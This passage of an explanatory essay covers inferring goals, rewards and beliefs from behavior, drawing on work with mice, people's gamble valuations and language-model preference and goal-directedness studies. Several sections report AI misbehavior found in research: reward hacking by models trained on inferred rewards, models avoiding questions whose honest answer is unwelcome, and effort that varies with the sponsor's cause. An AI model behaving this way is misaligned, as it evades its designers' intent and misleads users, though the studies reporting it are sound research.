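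| Likes these moves and takes what it likes best | Repeats the old moves |
| Dislikes these moves and takes what it likes least | Repeats the old moves |
| Hates cheese and plans as badly as possible | Takes the new route |

One new maze can therefore rule out the three simple pairs, but only if the observer fixed them before the test. Armstrong and Mindermann let π cover the system's behavior in every situation, so someone can write the correct move for each maze into the planner or the reward. New environments never settle the question if an opponent can extend the list after every test. This is another reason for the rule against refitting in a changed-environment test.

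The mouse that hates cheese survives even with that rule. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying the reversed planner to the reversed reward then gives

$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) ,$$

which is the original policy again. This holds in every environment, so no experiment on behavior can separate the two, not even one with environments designed by the method of Amin and Singh. MEG doesn't attempt the distinction at all, since it gives the same score for pursuing a reward and for avoiding it.

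This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions about the mouse, because the two explanations make the same predictions. It also doesn't affect the comparison between a goal and chance, since either kind of mouse is responding to the cheese. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the mouse. Armstrong and Mindermann had this concern, as they were writing about AI systems that infer what people want in order to help them.

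Smaller errors about the planner also cause problems. Researchers usually assume that each step of delay shrinks the value of a reward by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines systems that discount the future differently. If such a system values a reward one step away differently from what the standard assumption implies, any reward function has an alternative that produces the same behavior but has a different best policy under standard discounting. Someone who inferred the wrong reward function and then planned with standard discounting would recommend the wrong actions.

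#### Replies to the theorem

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. Since behavior and simplicity alone can't produce this agreement, people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them will be enough.

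Most methods already assume something about how an agent's behavior relates to its goal. Requiring β to be positive, or reliability to be above one half, rules out a mouse that hates cheese but systematically acts against its own preferences. One of the approaches that Armstrong and Mindermann find promising starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise and gradually adapts it to systematic mistakes. The assumption doesn't have to be exactly right. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't quite follow the softmax rule, with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. This extension covers a slightly clumsy mouse, but not one that systematically works against itself.

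The observer can also look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she decides to call. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he will probably win. The two rewards are exact opposites, and her call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check in her code whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and for a brain or a neural network, finding out what the internal variables stand for is a large part of the problem. If Alice is human, it would be easier to watch her play a hand where she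 knows Bob's cards, although that again relies on assumptions about how people act.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that behavioral experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the agent optimizes perfectly, its behavior generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can see everything and design the environments. It describes these conditions as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

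### Rewards inferred from language models

Several teams have tried to infer rewards from language models whose true reward they already knew. They used *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to write text that a separate reward model scores highly. Their reward model was a classifier for toxic language. The researchers collected text from the language model before and after training, fitted a reward that scores the later text higher, and compared it with the classifier.

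In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two small models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The inferred rewards classified toxic text with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the classifier used to train the models. They were therefore good detectors of toxicity but not exact copies of the original reward, since a copy would have made the same mistakes.

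Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, inferred rewards with a method that gives extra weight to pairs of texts that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They separately measured how well each reward classified held-out text and how far it was from the true reward. For classification, they used the AUC (the probability that the reward ranks a random good text above a random bad one). They calculated the distance after removing differences of scale and starting point.

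| Method | AUC on held-out text (higher is better) | Distance to the true reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's table, the reward that classified held-out text best was the farthest of the three from the true reward, although the paper's text describes it as the closest. An auditor who chose between the methods by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the reward that was farthest from the true one.

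Patel and colleagues also prove that their extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit. They infer that the result must become less ambiguous and no less accurate, but the constraints add stricter requirements on the same pairs of texts rather than new observations, so they can exclude the true reward along with wrong ones. The last row of the table suggests that something like this happened. The method still had practical value. When they trained a new model on the inferred reward, about 6% of its output was toxic, compared with 9% for a standard inferred reward and 4% for the true one.

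In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) kept a posterior distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. They divided the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. For a model with about a billion parameters, this left a far narrower posterior than a single round did. The two posteriors were about equally accurate as classifiers, so accuracy showed little about how much ambiguity remained.

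The ambiguity became visible when Bou and colleagues trained new models on the average reward from each posterior. The reward from the first round led to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the designers intended. The new model avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Training with the rewards from later rounds went much as it did with the true reward. Training on an inferred reward is a demanding changed-environment test because the new model moves toward texts that the reward overrates, few of which may appear in the original data.

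A narrow posterior doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and if no such sum is right, the posterior will still narrow around a wrong one. They also report that uncertainty about the reward rises with a text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This is nearly automatic for a weighted sum, because uncertainty about the weights has more effect on texts with extreme features. An auditor can use this uncertainty to flag unusual texts, but not to detect that the inferred reward is wrong about ordinary ones.

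## Tests on people and animals

We knew the imaginary mouse's goal, so we could check each score against it. Researchers studying real people and animals have only the scores. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports both a cross-validated score and a marginal likelihood for the same goal models.

### The goals people see in a moving dot

Baker and colleagues studied how people infer goals. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings took account of routes the alien had passed up. If it went around a wall with a gap in it, they thought it less likely to be heading for the goal behind the gap than if the wall was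 solid.

Four models competed to predict the ratings. Each assumes that people treat the alien as a softmax planner and work backwards from its moves to its goal, but the models allow different goals:

- Fixed goal: the alien heads for one place until it gets there.
- Changing goal: after each move, the alien may switch to another goal with some probability.
- Subgoal: the alien may visit one other square on the way to its final goal.
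- Last move: the alien is probably heading for whatever its most recent move brought it closer to.

The last-move model is the closest of the four to a simple reaction, because it ignores the rest of the path.

In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had earlier in the path. In a third, 23 participants watched an alien reach the same goal from several starting points, often through the same intermediate square. They then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation (*r*) with people's judgments under bootstrap cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to resampled data and tests it on the data left out. It also gives the log marginal likelihood (LML) of the aliens' paths.

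| Model | Current goal, *r* | LML | Earlier goal, *r* | LML | New start, *r* | LML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | −773.6 | 0.57 | −1118.5 | −0.03 | −457.2 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | −641.9 | 0.95 | −832.4 | 0.54 | −294.3 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | −651.6 | 0.58 | −860.1 | 0.96 | −236.5 |
| Last move | 0.96 | −778.5 | 0.91 | −1068.1 | 0.54 | −391.5 |

In each experiment, correlation and marginal likelihood rank the same model first but order the others differently. In the first experiment, the last-move model ranks second by correlation and last by marginal likelihood. In the second, the subgoal model has nearly the best marginal likelihood but predicts people's judgments poorly.

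The two scores disagree partly because they concern different data, not just because they use different scoring rules. The correlations measure how well each model describes what people inferred, while the marginal likelihoods measure how well each model explains the paths, which the experimenters drew. We therefore can't tell how the marginal likelihood would have ranked the models as explanations of the ratings. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains the paths they see, which would explain why the same models came first on both scores.

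The changing-goal model no longer did best in the third experiment, which comes closest to a changed-environment test. That model treats each detour through the same square as a change of mind, so it predicts further arbitrary changes on the next trip. The subgoal model, like people, predicts that the alien will pass through that square again.

However, the maze stayed the same, and the experimenters had built subgoals into many of the new paths. They also refitted the models for each experiment, and the best switching probability for the changing-goal model rose from 0.25 in the first to 0.65 in the second. The fall from 0.95 to 0.54 therefore reflects different aliens as well as a different task. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already used the same approach to predict what an agent would do when its environment's constraints changed.

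None of the four models allows for an alien without goals, because the instructions ruled that out. Baker and colleagues were working on an extension in which the observer also infers whether a moving thing is an agent.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Several teams have inferred rewards from the same recordings of mice, from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Twenty mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark labyrinth whose paths repeatedly split in two, with 127 junctions and endpoints in total. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one endpoint, at most once every 90 seconds. The other ten had enough water at home and found none in the labyrinth. The thirsty mice learned the route to the water, which takes six correct three-way choices, after only about ten successes.

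A fixed reward for places can't easily explain a mouse that goes to the water, drinks and then heads home. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, therefore let the reward change during each trip:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s) .$$

Here *u<sub>k</sub>* is a map that assigns a reward to every place, and α<sub>*k,t*</sub> is the weight of that map at step *t*. The weights can drift only slowly.

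Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, 200 by the thirsty mice and 207 by the others. They fitted the model to 80% of the trips and scored it on the rest. For the thirsty mice, they found one reward map centered on the water and another centered on home, and home became more rewarding than the water after about six seconds. For the other mice, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which assigned reward to places throughout the labyrinth.

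This model predicted the held-out trips much better than two older methods that infer a single fixed reward, and better than random choice. Its advantage is probably a little inflated, because Ashwood and colleagues also used held-out trips to choose the number of maps and other settings. They report no marginal likelihood in the main text, so we don't know whether it would have favored the same model. With two maps, the model has roughly 300 adjustable numbers for about 4,000 decisions, but the limit on drift makes it less flexible than this count suggests.

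Random choice was the only model compared that had no reward. A device model that lists the probability of each turn at each junction, depending on how long the mouse has been in the labyrinth, could also describe mice that first go in and later come out. So the result shows that models with changing rewards predict the behavior of mice better than models with fixed rewards, but it doesn't show that rewards predict it better than habits.

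Later studies mostly compared reward models with each other. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) models mice as switching between separate intentions, such as "thirsty" and "tired". This model predicted held-out trips better than the one with drifting weights. For the mice that weren't thirsty, it also had a lower (better) Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the maximum log likelihood plus ln *n* for each parameter, where *n* is the number of observations. The BIC roughly approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood, so both standards seem to favor switching in that group.

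In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke and colleagues (2025) included the animal's history in their model, which did better than models without it. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) reports a higher held-out log likelihood, −0.65 compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. The newer model uses three intentions, which correspond to seeking water, going home and exploring.

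If an animal's history matters this much, a goalless model with a memory would be a serious rival. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their most expressive predictive models left about 1.24 bits of uncertainty per decision, compared with 1.58 for a random choice among three options. They offered this figure as a benchmark for other models, but it isn't directly comparable with the scores of Ashwood and colleagues, who recorded a step every second, allowed the mouse to stay put and used only selected trips. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) raises the concern that such selection distorts the natural statistics of the behavior.

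Researchers can score goalless models in the same way. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes mice choosing between two ports, one of which gives water 80% of the time and the other 20%. After each trial, there is a 2% chance that the ports swap roles. The researchers fitted device models with memory, which are small machines with a few internal states, to 126 sequences of choices and scored them on 33 others. The training data also included swaps, so the test used new data from a familiar environment.

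All the labyrinth comparisons also tested the models in the same labyrinth where researchers had fitted them. The labyrinth is a tree, with only one route between any two places, so blocking a passage can't force a detour. Opening a wall to create a shortcut would be a more informative change, since a mouse that wants water and knows about the shortcut should take it. Moving the water would be a different test, because the inferred "water" map attaches its reward to a place. With the map frozen, the model would predict that mice go to the old endpoint, even if real mice followed the water.

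Another kind of check compares inferred rewards with measurements from the brain. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers rewards from 159 sequences of movements, such as grooming and sniffing, by mice in an open arena. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with measured changes in dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signaling reward. The dopamine data are useful because they are independent of the fit to behavior. But the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and dopamine could also rise with certain movements for reasons unrelated to a goal.

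### Putting a price on gambles

Economists have tested changes of setting more directly. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) combines data from 14 papers on how people value gambles with two possible prizes. Participants stated the *certainty equivalent* of each gamble, the guaranteed amount they considered just as good. The data cover 44 groups of people, with 72 to 8,906 answers per group.

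In two of the models, people choose according to what they value. *Expected utility* weights the value of each prize by its probability and, in this version, has one parameter, which controls how quickly the value of extra money declines. *Prospect theory* also allows for distorted probabilities and has four parameters. These models were compared with two machine-learning methods, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and kernel regression. Both methods are device models because they map prizes and probabilities directly to a price.

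Andrews and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation within each group. Both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict the answers of another. They divided each error by the smallest error any model achieved when fitted to the new group itself. The 5th and 95th percentiles of this ratio were 1.02 and 2.62 for prospect theory, and 1.02 and 6.42 for the random forest. So the random forest sometimes predicted a new group as well as prospect theory did, but its largest errors were much worse. The difference shrank when they fitted the models to three groups instead of one.

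Cross-validation within a group was also a poor way to tune the machine-learning methods. The settings Andrews and colleagues chose this way gave worse predictions for other groups than the default settings did.

The random forest's predictions got worse because the gambles changed, not because it had learned quirks of one group of people. Andrews and colleagues tested this with data from 30 countries, where nearly all participants had valued the same 27 gambles. With the gambles held constant, the range of errors in new groups was about the same for every method.

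A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this value exactly, and so can a decision tree that always predicts $3. They then see a gamble that pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and value it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3. In the real data, three groups saw the same two prizes in every gamble, and only the probabilities changed. The random forest's error in a new group averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of those three groups, and about 1.4 times after training on any other group.

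Andrews and colleagues scored predicted prices by squared error, so we can't infer from their scores how the marginal likelihood would rank the models. A standard random forest has no prior over its possible predictions, so someone would have to add one before comparing it with the other models by marginal likelihood.

### How much a theory captures and how much it rules out

An error of a few dollars may be large or small, depending on how predictable people are. For this reason, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed comparing a theory with the best possible prediction from the same information. In the notation of *Theory as data compression* (2026), the *completeness* of a theory with possible rules *f*<sub>θ</sub> is

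$$\kappa = \frac{e(f_b) - \inf_\theta e(f_\theta)}{e(f_b) - e(f^*)} ,$$

where *e* is the expected error, *f<sub>b</sub>* is a simple baseline and *f\** is the best predictor. If the mouse in the corridor really goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and the observer records only where the cheese is, the goal model has a completeness of 1. It still gets every fifth choice wrong, but nobody with that information could do better. If the observer also recorded hunger, and hunger predicted the misses, the same model would become less complete. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues stress this dependence on the data and the recorded features.

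The device model "go toward the smell" also has a completeness of 1, and so does any reward table that can fit everything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore added a measure of *restrictiveness*. They generate random data sets that meet basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less, and test how well the theory fits them. A theory that fits almost any of these data sets isn't restrictive.

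An observer can invent mice for the maze by drawing the probabilities of the four moves at random in each of the 24 starting squares. The reward table fits every invented mouse perfectly, so its restrictiveness is 0. The cheese reward has one adjustable number, while the invented behavior varies in 72 independent ways. On average, fitting the cheese reward removes only 1/72 of the squared error left by predicting a probability of 1/4 for every move, so its restrictiveness relative to that baseline is 71/72, or about 0.99.

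An older measure by the economist Reinhard Selten takes a theory's rate of correct predictions and subtracts the share of possible outcomes the theory allows. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, explains why this doesn't work for formulas with a few parameters. Their predictions form a curve or surface in the space of possible behavior. That curve or surface has zero volume, so the measure subtracts nothing, however closely the formula can approximate other behavior.

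Einsiedler also argues that a theory includes the parameter values its supporters consider plausible. To measure completeness without fitting, Einsiedler draws parameter values from a prior and averages the errors of the resulting predictions. The data are the certainty equivalents that 179 people in Zurich gave for 25 gambles. With priors based on earlier studies, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85%. *Disappointment aversion*, a theory in which people give less weight to the better prize, kept only 3%.

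Without their priors, the formulas ruled out little behavior, and the more flexible ones fitted better. Including the priors removed this trade-off between restrictiveness and fit. Prospect theory was then about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and far more complete.

This approach resembles the marginal likelihood, since both judge a theory by its prior. But the marginal likelihood averages the probabilities of the data and then takes the logarithm, whereas with the log score as its measure of accuracy, Einsiedler's method takes the logarithm first and then averages. For the mouse with 80 trips to the cheese in 100 and a uniform prior on reliability, the order matters a great deal:

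| Model | Log marginal likelihood | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, reliability from 0 to 1 | −52.3 | −100.0 |
| Goal, reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 | −50.7 | −51.2 |
| Chance | −69.3 | −69.3 |

With the wide prior, the marginal likelihood strongly favors the goal model over chance, while the average log score favors chance by 31 nats. The marginal likelihood depends mostly on the few reliabilities near 0.8 that predict the data well, but the average log score gives full weight to the bad predictions from all the others. With the narrow prior, both scores favor the goal model. Einsiedler measured the three theories by completeness and restrictiveness, so the results don't show whether the marginal likelihood would rank them differently.

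### New people and new situations

In the data on gambles, the economic models and the machine-learning methods stayed about equally good when the people were new but the gambles were the same. When the gambles were new, the methods that had been slightly better within a group became the riskier choice. Holding out whole groups of people is therefore not enough if all of them faced the same situations. Similarly, in the simulation by Busemeyer and Wang, the best model for small payoffs did worst for large ones.

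The priors for a theory can also suit some situations better than others. Einsiedler found that priors for prospect theory taken from earlier studies suited gambles over gains better than gambles over losses, even though the theory is meant to cover both.

The evidence from real behavior is still narrow. The clearest reversal concerns the pricing of simple gambles, and *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) calls for more work on how widely it holds. The change of winner in the alien experiments has several possible causes. The reward models for mice have been tested only on predicting more trips through the same labyrinth, so they provide no comparable evidence yet.

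## Tests on language models

Language models are easier to test than mice. A researcher can ask fresh copies of a model the same question thousands of times, change one detail of the situation, or train a false belief into the model and see how its behavior changes. Most teams that run such tests judge an explanation based on a goal or belief by how well it predicts new behavior. They rarely compare it with a serious alternative that involves no goal, and they rarely compute marginal likelihoods.

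### One belief behind sixteen answers

The most thorough of these tests concerns beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from a criterion close to Dennett's, that a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case contained one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether the patient had the disease.

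They asked 16 separate questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and 12 of those included instructions about the payoffs, framed in one of three ways. For example, one prompt had the instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%. Another counted a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary screening, and a third was a bet that won nine points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. All three are the same problem for anyone who maximizes the expected payoff.

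If the model has a belief about a patient, a single number *z* between 0 and 1 should account for all 16 answers. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and α<sub>*j*</sub> and β<sub>*j*</sub> are the same for every patient. A stronger belief in the disease therefore always makes screening more likely. The model's numerical estimates scatter around *z* itself, which fixes the scale.

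They estimated α, β and the other shared parameters on about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and tested on the rest. In each test case they inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others, for example all 13 decisions from the three probability judgments. They scored the predictions with the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. For the most capable models, the predictions scored from 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers. Scores were much lower for weaker models.

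A harder test is to predict a model's choices in a setting without having seen examples from it. Suppose the inferred belief is that a patient has a 15% chance of disease. An observer who has seen the model handle only cost ratios and probability thresholds can still predict that it will accept the bet at nine to one, where the break-even probability is 10%, and decline it at four to one, where it is 20%. Smolin and Wilder made such predictions after leaving the framing, the domain, or both out of the fitting. For the best models, the predictions still explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, they were clearly worse than with examples, so an observer needs to know more about the particular setting to predict a weak model.

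Weaker models were also affected by framing, often needing a higher probability before they would act when the prompt described the action as a bet. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Asking a strong model for a probability also worked well as a measurement. That answer alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

The belief depends partly on the model and partly on the conversation. When two of the models reasoned about the same case in several separate runs before giving a probability, about half of the variation in their answers depended on which reasoning preceded the answer. An observer can therefore predict a decision better from answers that follow the same reasoning as the decision than from answers in a different run.

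### Why the belief may not encode anything it likes

Smolin and Wilder restrict the link between belief and action because a single real number can encode any behavior if the link is flexible enough. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can be written as the binary digits of one number, and a link that reads the *j*-th digit for the *j*-th decision reproduces all of them. The number would fit the decisions perfectly without being a belief about kidney disease, just as a memorized reward table fits a mouse's behavior without being a goal.

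Held-out answers prevent pure memorization, because the observer can't read a digit that depends on an answer not yet seen. But a flexible link could still learn any regular pattern, such as screening patients at low and high risk but skipping those in between. It would then predict new cases well, although nobody would describe a model that screens this way as acting on a belief about risk. Requiring β to be positive rules out such patterns before the test.

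Two less restricted variants did not predict held-out answers noticeably better than the simple version. One gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and the other replaced the straight line in the link with a flexible curve. A full marginal likelihood would probably have favored the simple version, since the variant with two numbers has 49 adjustable values in its prior alone, compared with seven for the simple version.

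Smolin and Wilder maximize something they call a marginal likelihood, but they use it only to fit their model, not to choose between explanations. They average over the unknown belief in each case, then pick the values of all the shared parameters, including the shape of the prior, that maximize the result. This is empirical Bayes, and the resulting number doesn't include a penalty for those fitted parameters.

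The rivals in this test are weak. Explained variance measures how much better the predictions are than always guessing the average answer, which amounts to a noise model. A stronger rival would be a device model that computes a risk score from the patient's age and diabetes, then compares it with the threshold in the prompt. It would transfer to new framings as well as a belief does, because it makes the same predictions. Observers who accept Dennett's criterion would call its score a belief, and others would want to look inside the language model.

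The study also provides little evidence about goals, because the prompts supplied the payoffs and each decision stood alone. In the mouse example, this would be like testing whether a mouse told to fetch the cheese has a consistent idea of where the cheese is, but not whether the mouse would go there without being told or keep trying after a setback.

### Goals given in a prompt

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask whether a model uses all its abilities for a goal that the prompt sets. They define

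$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where *R*<sub>π</sub> is the total reward the model earns, π<sub>0</sub> acts at random, and π<sub>*c*</sub> ranges over the policies open to a system with the same abilities. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could.

Suppose the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.6 on the scale from −1 to +1. If a separate test shows that it can identify the correct side by smell only 80% of the time, its score is 1. If it can do so 95% of the time, its highest possible average reward is 0.9, and its score falls to 0.67. Maximum entropy goal-directedness would be 0.19 nats per choice in both cases, because it depends only on the mouse's behavior.

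The experiments use simulated building blocks with unknown heights. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has an error of around 10%. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model estimated the height of a single block when that was the whole task. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured as carefully while building them.

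Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed of the eight models and used their abilities almost fully on some tasks. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how goal-directed current models are.

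The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This is a modest success for prediction, since a score on one task helps to forecast behavior on another. But a model may score low because it pursues its goal carelessly or because it also pursues a second goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that training may have instilled such a goal. The study used random action only as the zero point of its scale, and it didn't include a fixed routine like "measure each block once, then build", which might predict the careless models' behavior better than any goal does.

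#### Mazes with the same difficulty

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead changes the environment. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on grid-world mazes written out as text. The mazes range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model sees the whole maze and chooses one move at a time. The paper compares the model's moves with the best possible ones.

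They then reflected each maze, rotated it, transposed it, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same but would make a habit such as "go up and to the right" fail. None of them made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is good evidence against habits tied to a direction, but a rule like "step toward the goal symbol unless a wall is in the way" would also be unaffected by these changes. The model also made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls, as both that rule and a planner of limited skill would.

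In tests with keys, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. A reward only for reaching the goal doesn't predict this attraction to useless keys. The model may value keys, or it may have a habit of collecting them. Testing it with other useless objects could help separate these explanations.

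The researchers also trained classifiers on the model's internal activations and used them to recover a rough map of the maze and some of the model's planned moves.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) fits a goal to a language model's behavior, which none of the work above does. It applies the softmax rule to the model's moves, with the value of each state given by a weighted sum of features drawn from the model's activations. With many such features, a close fit to the moves used to fit the weights would be weak evidence of a goal.

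### Preferences between outcomes

To find goals that nobody put in the prompt, researchers ask models to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a language model picks *x* over *y* is then the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

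$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}} .$$

The list gives 124,750 possible pairs and the utility model has only two numbers per outcome, so a good fit isn't guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on choices they had not used for fitting, and accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. When the researchers asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

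Critics objected that some models tend to pick the same position, such as option A, regardless of the outcome listed there. Mazeika and colleagues present every pair in both orders and count such a model as indifferent between the two outcomes. This is a sensible way to estimate utilities, but it hides how well a rule that doesn't involve goals would predict the answers. If a model always answers "A" for some pair, the utility model gives each answer a probability of one half, for a log loss of 0.69 nats per answer, while the rule "always pick A" has a loss of zero. A fair comparison would score both explanations on the individual answers.

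Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, included such a position effect in their statistical model and found that it was large for several of the 20 language models they tested. They also addressed the complaint that models in earlier studies only stated preferences and faced no consequences, by making each model do the task it chose. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

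Wang and colleagues ran something close to a transfer test. They let models write whatever they wanted, then made up questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of question written by people, so what a model does when left alone seems to predict what it chooses later. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions, and the same study found that models prefer well-written questions, so the preference may partly reflect the quality of the writing. A fairer test would compare leisure questions with ordinary questions by the same writer.

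#### From choices to effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the clearest failure of a fitted utility function. It repeats the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and four kinds of outcome, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case, which makes them an excellent goal model by the usual standard of held-out prediction.

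They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% interval: 48.7% to 53.6%).

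When the prompt urged the models to make an effort, their entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without the urging, so the models could have done better. They also responded to the sponsor, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no cause attached. The utilities predicted further choices of the same kind almost perfectly but hardly predicted effort at all.

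Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices aren't evidence that an outcome motivates a language model. This is right about effort, but their result doesn't show that the preferences are meaningless. The model may not believe the sponsor is real, or may aim to give its user the same quality of work whatever the prize. A translator who prefers one charity to another might also translate equally well for both. A goal model can predict effort only if it includes beliefs and competing goals, and the utilities fitted to the choices include neither.

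Consistent rankings are also easier to produce than consistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that makes the person indifferent to exchanging one for the other. The judgments were so far from this that no single utility function could reproduce them. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the finding doesn't contradict the work on models' own rankings, but it shows that a system can rank outcomes consistently without having consistent quantities behind the ranking.

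### Changing what a model believes about its grader

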